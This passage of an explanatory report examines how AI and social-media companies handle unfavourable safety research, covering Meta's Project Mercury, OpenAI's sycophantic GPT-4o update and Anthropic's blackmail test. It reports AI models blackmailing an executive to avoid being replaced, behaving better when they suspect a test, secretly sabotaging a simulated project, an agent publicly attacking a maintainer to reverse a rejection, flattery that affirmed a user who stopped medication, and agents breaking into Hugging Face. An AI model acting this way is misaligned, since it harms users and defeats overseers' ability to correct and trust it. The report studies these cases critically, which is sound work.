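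Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their search terms for behaviour included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but nothing for loneliness, emotional dependence or suicide, so the search could easily miss the kind of research that most resembles Facebook's. They found no company paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, but their period ended in March 2025, the month OpenAI and MIT released their two studies of emotional use. The breakdown of papers by companies and universities adds up to 8,261, not the stated total of 9,439.

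One of the study's results does fit the reports about DeepMind. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, and it fell especially steeply at DeepMind. But it also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where DeepMind's rules don't apply, so the rules can't fully explain the decline.

### Damaging results that developers did publish

Developers have also published findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic disclosed the results of its blackmail tests, that its bioweapon filters had been switched off, and that Claude was sycophantic about relationships. OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users were in crisis. Years before most of these disclosures, Anthropic's researchers had shown that people, and the models trained on their preferences, sometimes choose a convincing, flattering answer over a correct one.

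OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is a weaker example. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI published the account on 21 July 2026, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. OpenAI might have disclosed the break-in anyway, but by then it could no longer keep it secret.

The disclosures disprove the claim that developers bury all unwelcome research. Developers could still be publishing selectively, like the company in the example, which released three of its ten unfavourable studies. Most of the disclosures also come from Anthropic, and its openness isn't evidence of how Google treats its own research.

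### What would settle the matter

A list of the studies a company has begun, even without their results, would narrow the uncertainty about what share were unfavourable. If three of the 12 published studies were unfavourable and readers learned that the company had completed 20, they would know that eight were missing. The true share of unfavourable results would then be between 15%, if all eight were favourable, and 55%, if all eight were unfavourable.

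If they also had the results, they could compare the release rates directly, which in the example are 90% for favourable studies and 30% for unfavourable ones. If the company had picked 12 of its 20 studies at random, it would have released three or fewer unfavourable ones only about 1% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The company might still say that the missing studies were weak or dangerous. To check that, someone would need the reviewers' decisions, their reasons, and drafts from before and after review. They would also need the same records for favourable studies, to see whether the reviewers were equally strict with them. DeepMind's system of multiple approvals probably already produces many of these records.

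The company would not have to publish every study. An independent reader could examine the studies in confidence and report only the release rates and the reasons. METR has done something similar, reviewing private evidence at four developers and publishing what the developers approved. A register that recorded each study at the start would also reveal work the company abandoned partway through.

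Strauss and colleagues instead propose giving approved researchers access to records of how AI products behave in use, with stronger privacy protection where access is wider. Outsiders could then do some of the missing studies, which would make the public less dependent on what companies choose to release. This would not show whether companies had released findings selectively in the past.

A fairly short list might be enough to settle the dispute at OpenAI. It would include every study the economic research team has begun since Chatterji arrived, what each one found, and whether the company published it. Research on jobs rarely contains anything dangerous, so OpenAI could release most of the list without a security risk.

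## When is "preliminary" or "unrealistic" a good reason not to act?

If OpenAI or Google had to explain why they never published certain studies, they would probably say that some of the evidence was not good enough. Companies often say the same when critics ask why they did not change a product. They can mean that a finding is preliminary, because the evidence is too weak to show that a problem exists, or that a test is unrealistic, because the problem shows up clearly but only in conditions unlike ordinary use. A survey of 40 real teenagers is realistic but preliminary, and surveying more of them would strengthen it. Repeating a test set in an invented office, however many times, would not make it realistic.

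### Facebook's notes on its slides

In its notes on the leaked Instagram slides, Facebook argued that the research was too weak to support the headlines. "Preliminary" was a fair description of the evidence in October 2019. Two years later, Facebook had run much larger surveys on the same subject but was still defending itself by criticising the old slides.

### Project Mercury

The company had also tried a stronger method than a survey. It began Project Mercury in 2019, and in 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stayed off it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company then stopped the work and did not publish the results. Carrier Management reports that this account comes from a court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The plaintiffs' lawyers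 chose the quotations from Meta's documents, which were not public when they filed in November 2025.

According to the filing, Meta concluded internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee asked whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies, which knew cigarettes were bad and kept quiet, if it withheld bad results and they leaked. The full question, in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), begins with "if", so the employee may have asked it before the results were in.

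Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study, meant to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, which are changes that people report because they expect them. He said that Meta stopped because the pilot failed to do this, and that it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better once they left. This explanation fits the internal remark about the media narrative, because someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable will probably expect to feel better without it. Meta therefore does not seem to have invented the explanation to defend itself in the lawsuit.

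The objection is scientifically serious. In a good drug trial, the comparison group takes a dummy pill, and patients don't know who has the real one. A study of leaving Facebook can't do this because everyone knows whether they have left, and expectations easily influence how people rate their own moods. Stone is also right that other deactivation studies have the same problem.

But the objection shows only that the pilot may have overstated the benefit of leaving, not that there was none. Researchers would see the pattern Stone describes if expectations had produced the whole improvement, but also if Facebook really did make some people unhappy and those people had noticed.

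Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the participants that leaving usually lifts people's mood and the other half that it usually makes no difference, and explaining the deception afterwards. If both halves improved equally, expectations would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also measure something that depends less on belief, such as how long people sleep. So Stone gave a good reason not to repeat the pilot on a larger scale, but a much weaker one for dropping the question. He gave no good reason for keeping the result from outside scientists, who could have judged the flaw and perhaps found a way round it.

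Guess, Kim and colleagues, including Meta researchers, produced better evidence the same year, in two large randomised experiments before the US election of November 2020. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first of those weeks. The gain for Instagram was 0.041. If 100 people stood in order of mood, a gain of 0.060 would move the person in the middle past about two others. Participants still knew whether they were on the platform, so expectations could explain some or all of even this small gain. But a small average can also hide a larger effect on a minority.

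These results suggest that Meta was right not to treat a one-week pilot as a measure of how much harm Facebook does. Meta also deserves credit for taking part in the experiments, which shows that it did not give up all such research when it dropped Mercury.

The plaintiffs add that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury concerned Facebook, and the passages quoted from it don't mention teenage girls, so it doesn't prove Meta's answer was false. But Meta had tried to measure how one of its products affected people's mental health, and Congress would surely have wanted to know that.

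### How much evidence is enough?

In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in 2026, Mark Zuckerberg explained why he had lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. According to Fortune (2026), he said he cared about letting people express themselves, and that the anecdotes others found convincing had not struck him as "clear evidence" that the filters would be harmful. Anecdotes are weak evidence, and a ban does restrict people, but clear evidence is a demanding standard, and a company often needs much less to justify a safeguard. How much it needs depends on how burdensome the safeguard is and how bad the harm would be.

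Suppose a new chatbot feature has a 10% chance of harming its users, and the developer tests it with a small pilot that flags 80% of harmful features and 30% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such features, 100 would be harmful, and the pilot would flag 80 of those along with 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 350 flagged features would be harmful, so a bad result raises the chance of harm from 10% to about 23%, and a spokesperson could still truthfully say that the feature is probably harmless.

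Now suppose that a harmful feature does 5 units of damage a month, and that a reminder to take a break would prevent all of it but also reduce use, a loss equal to 1 unit a month. The reminder is worth adding if the chance that the feature is harmful is above 20%. It wasn't worth adding before the pilot, but the pilot's weak result is enough to justify it, because the reminder would now prevent an average of 1.14 units of damage a month for a loss of 1.

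Changing one number at a time shows when it would not be.

| What changes | Chance of harm after a bad pilot | Chance needed to justify the safeguard | Decision for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 20% | Add the safeguard |
| The chance of harm was 5% to begin with | 12% | 20% | Wait |
| The pilot flags 50% of harmless features | 15% | 20% | Wait |
| The safeguard costs 3 units a month | 23% | 60% | Wait |
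| The harm is 50 units a month | 23% | 2% | Add the safeguard |

If the harm is 50 units a month, the developer should add the safeguard before running any pilot, because even a clean result would leave a 3% chance of harm, which is still above 2%. When the possible harm is very large, a clean result from a weak study shouldn't reassure anyone much.

Waiting is the right choice in three of the five rows, but it helps only if the developer uses the time to learn more. Suppose a better study would detect 90% of real harms and flag only 5% of harmless features, with errors independent of the pilot's. A second bad result would raise the chance of harm from 23% to 84%, enough to justify even the 3-unit safeguard. A good result would lower it to 3%. If the developer cancels the research instead, the chance stays at 23%, and the developer can keep calling the evidence preliminary indefinitely.

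When a safeguard is easy to add and remove, like the reminder, the developer can add it now, run the better study, and remove it if the study finds nothing.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI faced a similar decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of what went wrong. Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy or draw on the company's research on emotional reliance.

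OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and ChatGPT began to flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a case in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of this could affect many people. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On 2 May it said releasing the update had been "the wrong call".

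The testers' unease was very preliminary evidence, since it consisted of a few people's impressions and no measurements. The user ratings were more precise, but they measured the wrong thing, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that 90% of overly flattering updates would do well in a user trial, compared with 70% of sound ones. If there is a 10% chance that an update is too flattering, a successful trial raises that chance to 12.5%. With these invented figures, the ratings OpenAI relied on should have made it slightly more worried about flattery. A short delay to check some of the new model's conversations for flattery would have done little harm.

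In OpenAI's defence, this warning is famous because it proved right. In its account, the company doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, overruling them would usually be reasonable, although a quick check would still have made sense.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over concerns of this kind even when user ratings are good. It also volunteered that it had overruled its testers, which outsiders would have struggled to find out. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief points out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

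### An invented company

Critics call Anthropic's blackmail test unrealistic. In its full report of June 2025, Anthropic accepts that the scenario was artificial and describes how its researchers made it so. Companies can make a stronger version of this objection when the tested product was never released, as Meta has said of one of its chatbots.

The model plays "Alex", which monitors the fictional company's email and has instructions to promote American interests. It discovers that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and plans to replace it with a system that has different goals. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed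 with him. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80, and the older GPT-4o in 15.

The 96% blackmail rate is almost no evidence of how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use, because the researchers were searching for a situation in which it would. The rates are also a poor way to rank developers, because the researchers did not search for situations in which other companies' models would blackmail. Anthropic adds that the prompts put the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have hinted that the model was supposed to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

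But a contrived test can show that safety training has a gap. If developers expect that training to prevent blackmail, a single clear failure, even in an artificial setting, shows that it doesn't always do so. The test also allows fair comparisons between versions of the same scenario. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. When they kept only the threat, Opus 4 still did so in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped. Instructions that included a ban on using people's private affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. This result is useful to businesses that plan to rely on such instructions, because the instructions reduced blackmail but didn't stop it.

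In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at AISI compare research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, studied recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising. Summerfield and colleagues say that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes, lacks proper controls and fails to rule out more ordinary explanations.

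The blackmail test had a control condition, so the criticism about missing controls is weaker here. The point about more mundane explanations is stronger, because the model may just have been continuing a story about a threatened AI the way science fiction would lead a reader to expect.

Anthropic's researchers later concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that the model had treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on the behaviour of AIs in its original training text. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Training it on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

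Anthropic still treated the blackmail result as a real fault. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without tools for sending emails or taking other actions, so Claude had not learned how to behave in such settings. Anthropic was right to act on this, because a real company's inbox can also look like the start of a drama, and a blackmail threat does the same damage even if the model is only playing a part.

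### Tests closer to real use

In a more recent Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that the importance of a contrived result depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

An unrealistic test can understate the danger, although people usually assume it exaggerates it. A model that recognises a test may behave better. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real situation. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

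Asking the model to consider whether it was in a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail. Even if every run in which the model gave no verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been 30%, compared with at least 86% when the model wasn't asked.

Later evidence is also mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers, but it also cites experiments in which models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. In one of the scenarios that Lynch and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs. These included seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to mean much. So someone who knows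 only that a test was unrealistic can't tell whether the true rate of misbehaviour is higher or lower than the rate in the test.

Researchers have therefore begun to measure realism. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 people rated test scenarios an average of 4.10 out of 5 for plausibility, naturalness and similar qualities. But people's ratings can't show whether a model would notice that it was being tested, so in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers checked whether models could tell test scenarios from records of real coding work at the institute. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that runs the model inside the real software that agents use instead of an imitation.

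OpenAI has tried to predict ordinary misbehaviour before release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies and compared their frequency with how often they occurred after release. When the frequency of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The predicted rates can still be badly wrong. For one fault, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

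This is a much better way to estimate how common a fault is, but it can't replace the blackmail test. Williams and colleagues expected to be able to detect a new fault only if its rate was at least about three in 100,000, and most of their data came from ordinary chats, not from agents with access to a company's email. A rare and serious failure might never appear in that sample. The researchers also call traditional tests crucial for finding rare dangers.

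In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no case in real use that resembled the blackmail test. Lynch and colleagues now cite one that comes fairly close. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and one of its maintainers rejected the change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This case doesn't make the test's 96% figure more accurate, but it makes it much harder to dismiss the behaviour as something that happens only in invented scenarios.

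### Telling a sound defence from an excuse

A company that sincerely thinks a finding is too weak or artificial will usually try to run a better study. Facebook did this with its Instagram surveys, then kept the results private. Meta dropped Mercury, though it took part in the larger experiments the same year. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and Anthropic investigated why its model had resorted to blackmail. If a better study would be unethical or far too expensive, the company should explain this and decide on a safeguard using the evidence it has.

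The timing of a company's caveats also matters, because it is easy to find faults in research after seeing an unwelcome result. Facebook annotated its slides two years after its staff presented them, and only after the slides leaked. Williams and colleagues did much better by registering their hypotheses and fixing their predictions for one model before looking at the outcome, although they had updated their method after that model's release. They then reported that one hypothesis had failed, because their method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

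Stone says Mercury's staged design was in place from the start. If so, the original plan may state what result would have counted as overcoming expectation effects and what Meta intended to do if the pilot failed. Meta could support his account by publishing that plan.

The most revealing check is whether the company applies the same standard to favourable evidence. Facebook objected to causal claims based on girls who said Instagram made them feel worse. But in her public reply, Raychoudhury, its head of research, cited girls who answered the same questions by saying it made them feel better. Such answers can't show a benefit if they can't show harm. OpenAI similarly needed to ask whether users would have rated a flattering model just as highly.

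A developer that dismisses the blackmail test as contrived can't cite a good score on it as reassurance. Kutasov and colleagues applied this standard to Anthropic's results. After training on scenarios similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. They warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

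## What has come out only through lawsuits?

Meta doesn't have to publish its original plan for Project Mercury, but a court can order a company to hand over that kind of document in a lawsuit. Lawsuits have already revealed a good deal about how Meta handled the safety of its AI chatbots, and this material is probably the closest equivalent to the Facebook Papers for an AI product. Similar suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage, when it is easy to mistake allegations for evidence.

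### From complaint to courtroom

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, accusing the company of misleading the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. Meta had not yet released the AI companions that later became part of the case. In June 2024, the judge denied Meta's request to dismiss the suit, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

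In discovery, the next stage, companies object to giving their opponents confidential papers, so judges usually issue a protective order. The order lets a company mark documents as confidential and forbids the other side to reveal them. The plaintiff's lawyers may therefore read hundreds of studies that they can't discuss in public.

The public sees a document only when a lawyer includes it in an open filing, a judge unseals it, or a witness discusses it at trial. In New Mexico, messages about the chatbots came out in a filing about a week before the trial began on 2 February 2026. Anyone could then watch the testimony, but Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) says its broadcast covered only what happened in front of the jury. That left out the lawyers' arguments when the jury was absent, which often concern what evidence to exclude.

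### Meta's tests of its chatbots

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for the state, which had hired him to analyse Meta's internal documents (Hughes, 2026, *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial*). He presented an internal report of 6 June 2025 on Meta's red-teaming of a chatbot product. The product failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. It failed a test when it broke Meta's own content policies, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

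As with Anthropic's blackmail test, these rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong, because red-teamers deliberately try to get bad answers. But a child who wants a sexual conversation, or an adult who wants one about a child, will try too, and a product that fails more than half the time under those conditions has a serious weakness.

The main dispute is about which product Meta tested. It partly concerns AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots, which launched in July 2024. McCoy testified that the report showed how the product performed "when it was deployed". Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote on X that "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product", and that finding such problems is why the company runs tests. Axios, which broke the story, seems to have accepted Meta's correction. NYU Tandon preserves the original headline,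 which didn't mention that the product was unreleased, but the article is now titled *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

If Stone is right, Meta did the right thing by testing a product hard, finding that it was dangerous and keeping it off the market. Treating that result as proof that Meta had exposed children to the product would be unfair and would give other companies a reason to test less.

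His reply leaves out how the chatbots teenagers were already using would have scored. Teenagers could talk to Meta's AI companions until January 2026, seven months after the report. If the live versions did much better on the same tests, publishing their scores would be a strong defense for Meta.

The tests may also have been too lenient about romantic conversations with children. Until August 2025, Meta's written guidelines said a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta later called that passage an error. If the red-teamers used those guidelines in June, they would have passed some conversations that most parents would call failures.

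### The messages about AI companions

The messages in the January filing date from early 2024, around the time Meta released its companions. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes objections from several senior people. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market under-18 romantic AI characters to adults. Antigone Davis, who in 2021 had told senators that the Instagram research was no bombshell, agreed because such characters sexualise minors. Nick Clegg feared that sexual conversations with teenagers could become the companions' main use, and asked whether Meta really wanted them to be known for that.

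The state argued that Zuckerberg had overruled these people. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that Meta's generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Two employees also discussed romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

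Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. He said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create under-age romantic ones. In one message that supports him, an unnamed employee reported in February that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance.

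So the charge that Zuckerberg wanted chatbots to have explicit conversations with all minors fails on the state's own evidence. The charge about parental controls is stronger, and Stone's quoted reply doesn't address it. But that charge still relies on what employees said Zuckerberg had decided, because the filing cited no messages that he wrote.

Journalists had already reported in 2025 that Meta's chatbots would role-play sexually with users of all ages. The lawsuit revealed that Meta's safety staff had warned about the risk before or around the time of release. The week before the filing became public, Meta said it had suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it built a new version.

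### Older research in the trial record

The judgment also cites internal findings about Facebook and Instagram, some as troubling as any in the documents Haugen took. Most of the findings were old when the trial began.

| Internal document | Finding | Age when the trial began |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of recommendations, June 2019 | 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers | 6 years 8 months |
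| Staff chat, October 2020 | "People You May Know" led to 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules | 5 years 4 months |
| "Late Night Use" presentation, August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use | 3 years 6 months |
| Messages on AI companions, January to March 2024 | Safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors | About 2 years |
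| Red-teaming report, June 2025 | The chatbot product failed 54.8% to 66.8% of tests, depending on the subject | 8 months |

These percentages need as much care as the Instagram surveys. The 80% figure comes from one employee's message and is a share of the connections that broke Meta's rules, so it doesn't show what share of all contacts between adults and children were harmful. The late-night study describes patterns of use, not diagnosed addiction. It was a defence exhibit, so both sides put unflattering research into the record.

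### What the two juries found

On 24 March 2026 the New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) summarises the verdict as a finding that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. The legal question was whether Meta had misrepresented its platforms or left out things users should have known. Meta's lawyer had told the jury that the company repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

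To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many users under 18 in New Mexico would have stayed off Meta's platforms if the company had properly told them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that harmed a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, and awarded her $6 million. She said that using social media from an early age had led to compulsive use and worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, as The Washington Times (2026) notes. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) calls both verdicts "guilty", but these were civil cases, so neither jury convicted anyone of a crime.

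New Mexico's case then went to a second phase without a jury. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community, and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that Meta must also prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI chatbots, and prevent adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a child. In his finding on these conversations, Biedscheid cites another expert, Brian Levine, and not McCoy's figures. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order sets no deadline for the new safeguards. Meta said it would appeal and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

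Judge Biedscheid's findings on disclosure could matter to AI developers. Meta regularly reports how much content breaks its rules, but he found these reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users or to correct Meta's earlier misstatements. One expert had testified that the reports measure what Meta detects, not what users experience. The judge also noted that Meta's home page has no direct link to its Transparency Center, where the reports are, and that users don't see them when signing up. Someone could make the same complaint about a 200-page system card. The ruling binds no AI developer, though, and a higher court may overturn it.

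The judge also found that Meta's platforms contribute significantly to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He relied partly on an estimate that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That estimate covers every company's platforms. It is based on a 2023 survey, and the analyst could adjust only for other influences the survey had recorded. A civil court has to decide what is more likely than not, and can do so while scientists still disagree.

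### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits, but relatively little of what they contain comes from documents that a court has forced the company to produce. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued later in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

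The eight states accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints do not independently confirm one another.

Most of the private suits are in California, where the courts can bring similar cases before one judge. In February 2026 a number of suits over ChatGPT joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, number 5431. Its plaintiffs include Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker who spent 63 days in hospital after coming to believe that he had found a way to travel faster than light, according to his lawyers in Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Coordination lets OpenAI produce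 a document once for many plaintiffs and lets one judge settle disputes over what the company must hand over.

Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* shows what a plaintiff can know before discovery. It concerns the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who killed herself in July 2025. Her mother has Alice's conversations with ChatGPT, and the complaint quotes them at length. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT at first directed Alice to a crisis line and to people she trusted, but by the summer of 2025 it was offering to be the one who sat with her in the dark.

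The conversations can't show why ChatGPT's replies changed. The complaint blames a series of updates that OpenAI designed to make GPT-4o more engaging, including the flattering April 2025 update. But OpenAI withdrew that update within days, more than two months before Carrier died, so it can't be the whole explanation. Later updates may have made the replies worse, as her mother alleges. The replies may also have changed because the conversations grew longer or more desperate. OpenAI could investigate by giving the same messages to earlier and later versions of the model.

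The complaint draws on remarks by OpenAI's staff to describe the company's motives. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether GPT-4o was safe. The complaint also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled the safety team and cut months of testing to one week. Fortune had earlier reported that the testing took nine days. Either would be short, but only OpenAI's records could show who objected, what the tests had found by then, and what Altman knew.

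Discovery could also show whether OpenAI's safety tools flagged Carrier's conversations, as they flagged Allan Brooks's. OpenAI's later work on ChatGPT's answers about suicide matters to current users, but it doesn't rebut a claim about what the company knew in the summer of 2025.

In the meantime, plaintiffs rely heavily on what OpenAI has volunteered. The Carrier complaint quotes its admission that GPT-4o had become "overly agreeable", and the states cite its account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such candour gives plaintiffs material for complaints, but a court can later order a company to produce whatever it withheld, and a jury may punish it for the concealment as well as the harm.

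### What a lawsuit leaves out

Discovery could reveal whether a company publishes selectively. If someone sued the invented company that published only 12 of its 20 studies, most of them favourable, the plaintiff's lawyers might see all 20 and could easily calculate the release rates. At trial, though, they would choose the unfavourable studies, and someone who followed only the trial would get an impression as lopsided as the one the company had given, in the opposite direction. The company's lawyers could show the jury the other studies, but a protective order might keep any study that neither side used out of public view.

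Fragments of internal documents can also mislead readers. In October 2026 a federal court in California released documents that Meta had tried to withhold as privileged. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta set a goal to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt and turned down internal proposals to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. Some readers took this to mean that Haidt's academic critics had worked for Meta. In *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) found nothing in the notes to suggest that Candice Odgers, one of the best-known critics, had done so. Odgers says Meta never approached her about what to say. An executive had also hoped that someone called "Gellman" would write a critical article. The statistician Andrew Gelman, presumably the person meant, says nobody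 at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt.

A settlement can end a lawsuit's disclosures just as they become most interesting. In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. The trial was due to last until October, but within ten days Meta had agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the deal as "building on our longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. The states secured money and new protections for teenagers without waiting years for appeals to finish, but the public did not hear the remaining two months of testimony.

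The deal creates an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. But Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) quotes one expert who read the terms and thinks the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. New Mexico, which went to judgment, did better on disclosure. Meta must report publicly on its compliance there twice a year for five years, unless it wins its appeal, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

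Settling with the states did not completely stop documents from becoming public, because individuals and school districts are still suing in the same federal proceeding. The documents about Haidt came out two months after the settlement. OpenAI would find it similarly hard to prevent disclosure by settling, since it would have to reach agreements with a large group of private plaintiffs and ten states in separate courts.

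The slowness of lawsuits is a bigger problem for AI than it was for Instagram. Internal research from 2019 on teenagers was still relevant to the app teenagers were using in 2026, but a developer will probably have replaced a chatbot model several times before a case about it reaches a jury. The evidence can still help plaintiffs win compensation and show how a company makes decisions, but it will usually come too late to warn that model's users.

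Lawsuits are also much better at exposing some kinds of findings than others. Carrier's mother can sue because she can point to a death and the conversations that came before it. Nobody can bring a similar claim over an evaluation showing that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the model hasn't injured anyone. States have more freedom because they can sue over deceptive safety claims, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. But Iowa knew about those tests because the break-in at Hugging Face had already made them public.

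## Would today's AI transparency laws have forced out the Instagram research?

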